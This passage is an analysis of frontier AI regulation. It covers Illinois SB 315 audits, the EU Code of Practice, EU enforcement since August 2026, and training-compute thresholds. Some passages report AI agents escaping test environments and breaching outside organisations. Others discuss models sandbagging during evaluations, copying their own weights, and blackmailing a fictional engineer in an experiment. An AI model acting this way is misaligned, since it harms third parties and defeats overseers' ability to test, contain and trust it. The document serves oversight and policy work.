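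The financial test in SB 315 would not settle the first complaint. METR took no fee, and social ties are not a financial interest, so a reviewer in its position could probably qualify if it disclosed the ties. METR's advice on Anthropic's 2023 policy would not disqualify it either, although accountants generally may not audit their own work. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally, which is a somewhat broader standard than the law's. In the same announcement, the company promises METR "employee-like access" and names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators.

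A strict ban on social ties would exclude many qualified auditors, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them have worked or studied together. The Act avoids this by requiring only that such ties be disclosed, which helps if readers can see the disclosures and judge them.

A company can end its arrangement with METR whenever it likes, but it can't skip the audit that SB 315 requires or veto the report. It can still hire a different auditor the following year, which gives an auditor that wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient. The Act also doesn't give the auditor a say over redactions. Auditors could follow METR's practice of stating in the report which conclusions depend on confidential evidence. A company would find it hard to justify redacting such a statement as a trade secret.

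### Who supported the audit

SB 315 began in January 2025 as technical changes to a lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. The Senate later replaced the entire text with the AI bill and passed it on 21 May 2026 after four floor amendments. Representative Daniel Didech had already proposed outside audits in a separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which also included child-safety rules for chatbots.

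The audit clause also draws on an older bill, SB 1047. Its requirements to assess the power of senior compliance staff and to have the lead auditor certify the results closely follow that bill's wording.

The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 as it went through the legislature. This was a change for OpenAI, which was not among the listed supporters of SB 53 even after California had removed the audit from it. Part of the Illinois bill's appeal is probably that companies still write the standard, which fits Anthropic's 2024 objection to penalties over a protocol's content before any harm has occurred.

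The Illinois audit checks compliance, whereas evaluators had asked for an estimate of how much danger exists. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of whether AI agents inside these companies could operate without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks from internal use. If a company promised in its own framework to commission such an assessment, the Illinois auditor would have to check that it did.

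### Auditing without an agreed safety standard

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those tests. The companies' public claims are also too general to confirm or disprove.

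Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Rival companies could then learn each other's methods in enough detail to copy them. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could join the debate over standards. The public could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

Defenders of SB 315 can reply that its auditors don't need a science of AI risk. Whether a company ran a promised test before release is a factual question, and auditors in other industries routinely check whether organisations follow their own written procedures. This is a good answer for precise promises, but Cotra's objection still applies to vague ones, because the auditor has to decide what the promise means before checking it. One auditor might interpret "we restrict access to the weights" as requiring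 a short list of named employees, while another accepts any password, and the company can hire the more lenient one.

The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from financial auditing, where such standards govern how an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and reports the result, but they don't specify how to test a language model or how many people should have access to its weights. Illinois hasn't assigned any agency to write a standard for AI audits, although its emergency management agency can recommend changes to the law in yearly reports from 2029.

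Auditors must describe their methods and the information they reviewed, so published reports could gradually make a common standard possible. How much others can learn from the reports will depend on redactions. METR's November assessment suggests that the most informative evidence may also be what a company most wants to keep from its rivals.

### Approved verifiers and an auditor registry in California

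Two later California bills focus on the auditors. SB 813 provides for a voluntary tier of state-approved verifiers, and AB 1405 for a registry of AI auditors. State approval addresses a weakness of the Illinois law, which lets a company hire anyone who meets a loose test of competence. But a company with poor safety practices can decline to use a voluntary verifier, whereas Illinois requires every large frontier developer to undergo an audit. A registry makes auditors easier to identify, but being listed isn't evidence of skill, and a registry alone doesn't require companies to hire them. No state yet both requires audits of frontier developers and approves the auditors.

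## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's Code of Practice sets requirements for a company's safety policy itself, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the company kept the promises in its policy, however modest they are. The Code names risks that every company must assess, describes how thorough the tests should be, and has companies send the results to a regulator.

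### A binding Act and a voluntary Code

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Four of these duties, on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security, apply only to models with systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act "relatively vague" about how companies should meet the four duties.

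The Code's Safety and Security chapter supplies the detail. Its other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to many more companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, and the AI Board, where member states meet, have confirmed that the Code is adequate, so signatories can now follow it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

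CSET describes this benefit as a "presumption of conformity", but a regulator could still find that a signatory had broken the law. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. They also describe the Code as an interim measure until the EU adopts a formal technical standard.

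A company that doesn't sign has the same four duties and must find its own way to show that it meets them. In practice, it may have to meet much the same standard as a company that signs, but with different paperwork. CSET expects the Code to indicate how much rigour regulators want from everyone. Andreas Mätzler is a lawyer who represents general-purpose AI (GPAI) companies before the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

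### Independent experts as drafters

The Commission had thirteen outside experts draft the code, unlike in the American states, where legislators and their staff wrote the bills while companies and advocacy groups lobbied them. The AI Office chose the experts for their expertise and independence, and required them to have no financial interest in the outcome. They led four working groups, three of which worked on safety. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio the one on technical mitigations, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the one on governance. Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on California's frontier AI report, was a vice-chair of the fourth group, on transparency and copyright.

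Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part in writing the code. The chairs received 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They also met national governments and members of the European Parliament, and held separate workshops for "providers", the Act's term for the companies that develop the models. The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the third in March 2025. The final text was due in early May, but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July.

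In a statement printed with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs and vice-chairs called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They also asked the Commission for reviews about every two years, emergency updates in exceptional cases, and far more technical staff. They had written the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and urged the Commission to keep to that range.

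### From framework to risk analysis

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's version of a frontier safety policy. California also requires a framework, but lets companies decide how much to promise on each of its ten topics. The Code requires the framework to be "state of the art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice, so in principle a company can't comply by copying its rivals' average policy.

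At least once a year, the company must assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. It must record each change and the reasons for it, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated framework within five business days of approving the change.

The company then identifies the risks. Every signatory must assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
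- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The Code treats persuasion as a separate category of risk, as OpenAI's 2023 policy did. California's definition of catastrophic risk has no equivalent. Companies must also consider a long list of other possible dangers, including discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power, and decide whether any of them is systemic.

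For each risk it identifies, the company gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The rules for testing are much more specific. Testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and must try to prevent the model from hiding its abilities. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. The company in the earlier example, which gives two biologists one afternoon with a model, might pass an Illinois audit but would fall well short of the Code's testing rules.

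The Code also addresses the possibility that a model behaves differently during testing. Its glossary says a model is being deceptive if it detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Companies must design tests whose results are a good guide to the model's behaviour outside testing, for example by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. The Code uses the researchers' distinction to set a standard for good tests, whereas California used it to decide which incidents companies must report.

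Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is about as safe as one that has already met certain conditions, or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must count the missing evidence as additional uncertainty.

After release, a company must give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to its most capable model, the model's visible reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. Unlike SB 53, the Code protects these researchers. The company may not retaliate against those who follow basic rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

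### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The Code turns capability thresholds into "systemic risk tiers". For each of the four compulsory risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. In its framework, the company outlines the safeguards that each tier requires and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

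Suppose a company sets a tier for models that substantially help people with an undergraduate science degree to make biological weapons, and its newest model tests just below that tier. The company can't treat the model as safe on that result alone, because the Code requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. The company chooses the size of the margin, which must be "appropriate". Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar margin.

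If the company decides the risk is unacceptable, it must not continue to develop, release or use the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. This rule resembles the bar on dangerous models that New York dropped, and it also covers internal use. Unlike New York's bar, however, it lets the company set the criteria and make the decision.

A company under pressure from a rival could revise its framework and raise a tier, so CSET is too optimistic when it argues that defining tiers in advance stops companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. The company would have to record its reasons, show that the new criteria keep the risk acceptable, and send the AI Office the unredacted text. The Code requires a company to approve its framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, but it is unclear whether this deadline also applies to revisions.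 A company that raises a threshold has to justify the change to a regulator with technical staff, whereas in California it only has to publish a justification.

### Safeguards and the security of model weights

The Code lets companies choose among safety mitigations such as filtering training data, refusing requests and limiting access to approved users. The mitigations they choose must withstand deliberate attack, including fine-tuning, and suit the way they release the model. Refusals alone would therefore be weak protection for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

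The security rules are much more detailed. A company must at least protect its weights from insiders and from outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Anthropic's 2023 promise was more demanding in one respect, because the company aimed to make theft expensive even for a state. The Code mentions "other expected threat actors", which could include states, but each company decides which attackers to expect.

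An appendix lists specific protections, including a register of every place the weights are stored, 256-bit encryption and background checks on staff. It treats AI models as possible insiders, so companies must isolate a model to reduce the risk that it copies its own weights elsewhere. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it explains how.

These rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. Thieves would gain little from stealing such a model, since they could download a better one. This is a marginal-risk test that uses other companies' AI models as the baseline. Anthropic in 2023 and California in SB 53 both ruled out that baseline. The reasoning is sound for theft, but the exemption will cover increasingly capable models as open ones improve.

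### Reports to the regulator

A company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It describes the risks both with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out, similar to OpenAI's 2023 plan to grade each model before and after mitigation. It also includes at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test so that officials can interpret the scores themselves, and the AI Office can ask for more.

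A company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company doesn't need approval before releasing a model. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report every six months.

The public learns much less, because companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny. California has almost the opposite arrangement, in which companies publish their frameworks and send the state relatively little. A company subject to both must publish its framework in California anyway, so the Code's limited publication requirement matters most for developers that SB 53 doesn't cover.

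The Code also specifies who inside the company is responsible for managing risk. To meet this requirement, a large company can take steps such as appointing a risk-monitoring executive who doesn't also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a checklist for assigning these responsibilities, based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries.

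### Incidents and near misses

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. It runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of model weights | 5 days |
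| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than most of these, but the European definition of a serious incident covers more. The theft of a model's weights can itself qualify in the EU, while in New York and California a company need not report it until someone is hurt. The Code's definition covers both an intruder gaining access to the weights and a model transferring them on its own. The wording is a little awkward for an ordinary theft, because it depends on whether the involvement of the company's model "led to" the breach.

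Companies don't have to file a separate report for a near miss, but the regulator can still learn of one in two ways. If a near miss gives a company good reason to doubt its earlier conclusion that a model's risks were acceptable, the company must update its Model Report and send the update to the AI Office. Incident reports must also include any related patterns that the company found in its monitoring, such as data on near misses.

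The Code has no equivalent of California's exception for deception in tests. Such an exception would rarely matter, because incidents are reportable only if they involve real harm or a real breach. A model that tries to blackmail a fictional engineer in an experiment has harmed nobody. But if a model breaks out of an experiment and attacks another company's computers, that is a real cyberattack, whatever the researchers intended.

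### How the text changed between drafts

The first draft organised its rules into measures, sub-measures and key performance indicators for judging whether a company had complied. In its example of how these might work as an if-then commitment, a model with capability X would need mitigations Y, guided by indicators Z. In March 2025 the chairs dropped the indicators to simplify the text and strengthened the reporting duties instead. The final version keeps the if-then structure, but each company specifies the capabilities and mitigations itself.

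As with SB 53, leaving the details to companies makes the rules easier to keep up to date, but it also means there is no common standard. Two companies can set different tiers for the same biological risk, and the AI Office has to judge whether both are adequate.

The Code's first draft listed "independent expert systemic risk and mitigation assessments" as a separate measure among the rules on governance. The final text moved outside testing to an appendix on model evaluations, next to the rules on how to test well. Outside checks on a company's procedures, which are closer to an audit, appear separately and apply only "as appropriate". Illinois did the reverse, requiring an audit but leaving model testing to the company. The Code's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator suggests that the drafters were worried about a shortage of qualified people.

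The drafters weakened protection for whistleblowers the most. The first draft included a separate measure for it. The final text lists not retaliating against employees who inform the authorities as one of seven examples of a "healthy risk culture", and a company could argue that it has such a culture without meeting every example. The drafters probably saw this as a matter for legislation, since the EU already has a directive on whistleblowers. But the chairs described existing protections as limited and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for reports about AI. Mätzler reports that the office has since launched one.

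### How far the Code exceeds industry practice

CSET concluded that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". It cited reviews that found that almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept, and that fewer than half of the companies in one review reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave company policies are consistent with this conclusion.

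Many of the Code's ideas appeared earlier in company policies, including capability tiers, safety margins and comparing models with and without safeguards. The drafters combined versions of these practices, applied them to every signatory and gave a regulator access to the evidence. Some requirements had little precedent in the early policies, such as forecasting when a model will reach the next tier and giving outside researchers free access to a version with few safeguards.

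The Code's wording is also firmer than that of many company policies. Like them, it relies heavily on the word "appropriate", but it defines the word as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A regulator can therefore dispute whether a measure was appropriate, whereas under most company policies only the company decides.

### Arguments about the Code's scope and detail

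One objection is that the Code narrows the Act. The Code's types of risk include risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but the four risks every company must assess mostly concern attacks and loss of control. A company could consider whether its model discriminates against minorities, conclude that the problem isn't systemic, and do nothing more under this chapter. Even if it finds that the risk is systemic, it doesn't have to set tiers if they would be unsuitable.

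The chairs reply that the Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities. They argue that weaker models can discriminate too, so a rule for the 5 to 15 most advanced companies would be a poor way to prevent discrimination, and that other EU laws apply to discrimination. This is a reasonable reading of the Act, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A bias that is tolerable in a small model could do much more damage in one that hundreds of millions of people use, and the Code itself treats a model's reach as a factor that can increase systemic risk.

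Companies have the opposite complaint, that rules this detailed will become outdated or force them to spend effort on paperwork. Anthropic had objected to prescriptive rules in SB 1047, and the Code contains more technical detail than that bill or SB 53. It also gives companies more flexibility. They can substitute equally good security measures, reuse earlier assessments that are still valid, and ask regulators to recognise a more efficient method that is at least as safe. Small companies can file less detailed reports. Because the Code is voluntary, a company with a better approach can use that to comply with the Act instead, though it must then explain it.

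The separate workshops for providers raise a question of fairness, because companies could also comment in the same surveys and working groups as everyone else. The chairs had good reason to consult them, since only the companies know how their training and security systems work, and the rules had to be ones that engineers could carry out. But the opening statements to the drafts describe changes without identifying who asked for them. An outsider can't tell from the drafts whether companies, academics or the chairs wanted the indicators removed. In California, by contrast, committee staff listed which amendments answered the opponents' concerns.

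### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller European developers, for whom the safety chapter may not matter yet. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and it is still not on the list of signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also absent. All three must comply with the Act for any model with systemic risk that they offer in the EU. CSET thinks the Code could influence practice worldwide, because training a model costs so much that a company is unlikely to train a separate one for each market.

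### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and fine companies (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

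The regulator faced an early test in the summer when, in separate incidents, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

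The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that only some developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions, because the Commission had already been talking closely with others. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she described questions about three subjects the Code covers: how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release.

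OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which cites a Euronews report. The Commission confirmed the requests in November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes questions about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the breach had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. A panel of independent scientists, appointed in June, helped write the questions. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

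The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test. The Code supports the regulator's position, since signatories recognise that they should manage risks throughout development, both before and after release. But the Code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act and probably can't extend it. If the lawyers are right, the promises that OpenAI and Anthropic made about unreleased models may be unenforceable when they matter most. The exemption would be harder to invoke for an agent that ran on a model already on sale.

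The AI Office is also trying to define who counts as a qualified outside evaluator, which Illinois left largely to companies. In July it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes criteria for expertise and for freedom from a company's financial, managerial or operational influence. The experts were broadly positive but asked for clarification on points including how to score financial independence, and the office may still revise its views.

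Regulators need enough staff to check companies' claims, and their ability to do so depends heavily on it. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, July 2025) argued that the Code's success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. The chairs had asked for 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 just before the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

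In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' computing power figures and test results and, where necessary, to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

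## Training compute as the legal definition of a frontier model

Regulators use companies' computing figures to determine which models the law covers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the American state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. Researchers originally proposed a compute threshold as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve testing. The state laws use the threshold as the whole definition, so a model below it is not a frontier model, whatever its capabilities.

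### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate needs only two numbers: how many parameters a model has (its weights, counted individually) and how many tokens it trains on.

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model's prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

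A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just above the European threshold and 12% of the American one. To reach 10^26, the developer could train the same model on 167 trillion tokens, or train a larger model with about 290 billion parameters on 58 trillion tokens.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek then turned V3 into its reasoning model R1 with a much smaller amount of further training. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named R1 as an example of a modern frontier model. R1 doesn't meet the bill's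 definition, because its total training compute is about a thirtieth of the threshold.

A developer can check the estimate against its hardware records. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the 100-billion-parameter model takes about 35 days to train. A model at the American threshold would take more than nine months to train on the same chips.

The committee's analysis wrongly gives this total as a speed, describing SB 1047 as covering models trained with 10^26 "floating-point operations per second". A computer that fast would train the 100-billion-parameter model in about an eighth of a second. The abbreviations probably caused the mistake, since engineers write FLOP for operations and FLOPS for operations per second. SB 53 itself correctly refers to a total.

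### From a filter to a definition

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, suggested that regulators could presume a general-purpose model might be dangerous if its training used more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations. Its contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wanted a measure that a developer could apply before training, when nobody can yet test what the model can do.

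President Biden used the same number in an executive order that October. Companies had to tell the federal government when they were training a model above the threshold, how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests, but the order did not restrict any model. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the order was aimed at the next generation. The order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

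The European Union wanted to cover models that already existed. In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the AI Act, the European Commission proposed stricter duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and in December negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 training operations. The Commission said this would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. A company whose model is above the threshold can still avoid the stricter duties, but it has to argue that the model has no systemic risk.

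California state senator Scott Wiener put the executive order's compute threshold in a state bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. SB 53 copies the order almost word for word, with a threshold of a "quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". New York and Illinois use the same figure. But the states attached much heavier duties to it than the order had. They also left out the order's lower threshold for biological models, even though Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because small, specialised models might be dangerous.

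Researchers continued to recommend using compute only as a filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is a good way to identify models that need further scrutiny, but that regulators should not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

### Counting reinforcement learning

In 2023, developers spent nearly all of a model's training compute on predicting text. They have since used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, and for any later fine-tuning by the developer, towards its threshold of 10^26 operations.

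The Act does not specify exactly which operations count as part of reinforcement learning. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model gives it an unusually long reinforcement learning run of 120 trillion tokens. If both steps count, the run adds 9.6 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to 1.08 × 10^26, above the American threshold. If only the learning step counts, the total is 8.4 × 10^25 and the model is exempt.

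The wording favours counting both, because the model can't learn from attempts it hasn't made. The AI Act is clearer on the related question of artificial training data. Its recitals, which explain how to interpret the law, count the compute used to generate that data.

### How efficiency changes what the threshold covers

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computation needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years with 2.8 × 10^24. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models. After two years, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations would perform about as well as one that would have needed 3.6 × 10^27 at the start.

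If the compute required to match a given model had fallen sixfold every year after Biden's order, then by December 2026, a little over three years later, matching a model trained at the order's threshold would have taken only about 4 × 10^23 operations.

These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues measured performance on benchmarks, which may not track a model's ability to help with a weapon. Some improvements also work much better in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10% on a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A startup with smaller runs might therefore gain less than the average.

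The California legislative committee's analysis attributes progress in AI mostly to larger training runs, and cites a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much compute as those of 2023. Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar argument against SB 1047, predicting that a fixed threshold would cover more and more companies. If compute had been the main source of progress, the leading models would have stayed well above the threshold of 10^26 operations.

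Whether the threshold should fall as efficiency improves depends on its purpose. A law meant to cover only the leading companies might reasonably raise it as they build larger models. But if the aim is to cover any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, because that ability doesn't become less dangerous when a better model appears. The California Legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, where it warned about smaller companies and models "behind the frontier".

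### Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 training operations, and in many cases "considerably less". Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that recent gains in capability had come mainly from algorithmic progress, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute were usually too high.

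Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, published the same information in a post that day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, reports his warning that a 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone can miss highly capable models. He also blamed reliance on that threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

The figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by McCandlish. Vladimir Nesov noted in a comment that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That seems likely, but Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

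SB 53 would still apply to Anthropic if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but most of the duties apply model by model. If a large frontier developer releases a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, it doesn't have to cover the model in its frontier AI framework or publish a transparency report for it. If the model escapes control and injures someone, the Act encourages the company to report the incident but doesn't require it to. A company whose models are all below the threshold has no duties under these provisions, however capable they are.

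This gap dates from the amendments of September 2025, which excluded models below the compute threshold. The July draft used compute only to decide which companies to regulate, and a company that qualified as a large developer had duties for its foundation models generally. Anthropic's smaller models would probably have been covered as long as one of its larger ones exceeded 10^26. The final text also uses compute to decide which of a company's models are covered. The committee lists this exclusion among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

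McCandlish said that Anthropic had called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. In 2024, by contrast, the company had asked California to let the state agency under SB 1047 raise the threshold but not lower it.

The proposal would regulate more of Anthropic's own models. McCandlish thinks it would affect the company more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, though he acknowledges that he doesn't know their figures. This makes the proposal look less self-serving, but a company also benefits from telling the public it needs less compute than its competitors. The current threshold exempts some leading models regardless of which company is most efficient, so the case for lowering it doesn't depend on that comparison.

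Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate. SB 53 became law 14 months before the disclosures, so a threshold of 10^25 would cover roughly the level of ability that 10^26 covered when Newsom signed the Act. Legislators would need to lower the threshold to about 10^24 by early 2028 to keep covering that level.

### Who can change the threshold

| Text | Threshold | How it can change |
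|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | The commerce secretary sets new technical conditions |
| SB 1047, August text | 10^26, plus a cost threshold | A state agency issues yearly regulations, with a board's approval |
| SB 53, July draft | 10^26 | The attorney general issues regulations |
| SB 53, final text | 10^26 | The legislature passes a new law, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
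| AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission amends the number or designates individual models |

Committee staff wrote that the threshold might become outdated, because the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm could fall as training became more efficient. Legislators still removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer, another change the committee lists as a response to opponents. The Department of Technology can recommend replacing compute with a test of capability.

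The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so even if legislators acted on the advice within months, the new threshold would probably not apply until 2028. At the sixfold rate, a model would by then need a sixth of the compute to reach a given level of performance that it needed when the department gave its advice.

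One argument for leaving the decision to the legislature is that lowering the threshold could impose duties on companies that had no reason to expect them, and elected representatives are more accountable for that choice than an agency. Companies can also plan better around a number that rarely changes. But legislators could have kept changes by regulation predictable by limiting the attorney general to a set range or requiring a year's notice.

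The European Commission has much more freedom. It can amend the 10^25 threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states block the change. It can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence. According to the committee's analysis, which quotes Bommasani and colleagues, this evidence includes the model's size and training data, the estimated cost and energy use of training, its results on capability tests, and its reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of independent scientists can also issue an alert about a model below the threshold.

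The panel could, for instance, alert the Commission to a small but dangerous model distilled from a larger one, even if training the small model took only 10^24 operations. California's definition would exclude that model until the legislature passed a new law. The European approach gives small developers less certainty, because they may learn only after releasing a model that it has systemic risk.

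California may soon rely less on the compute threshold. In November 2026, a state report called for mandatory baseline safety standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators adopt such standards, training compute could determine which extra duties a company has rather than whether it has any duties at all. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions in implementing SB 53.

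### Choosing between compute and capability

Bommasani and colleagues compared possible thresholds by how early a developer can apply them, how easily it can measure them, and how well outsiders can verify the result. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider similar criteria when it recommends a new definition.

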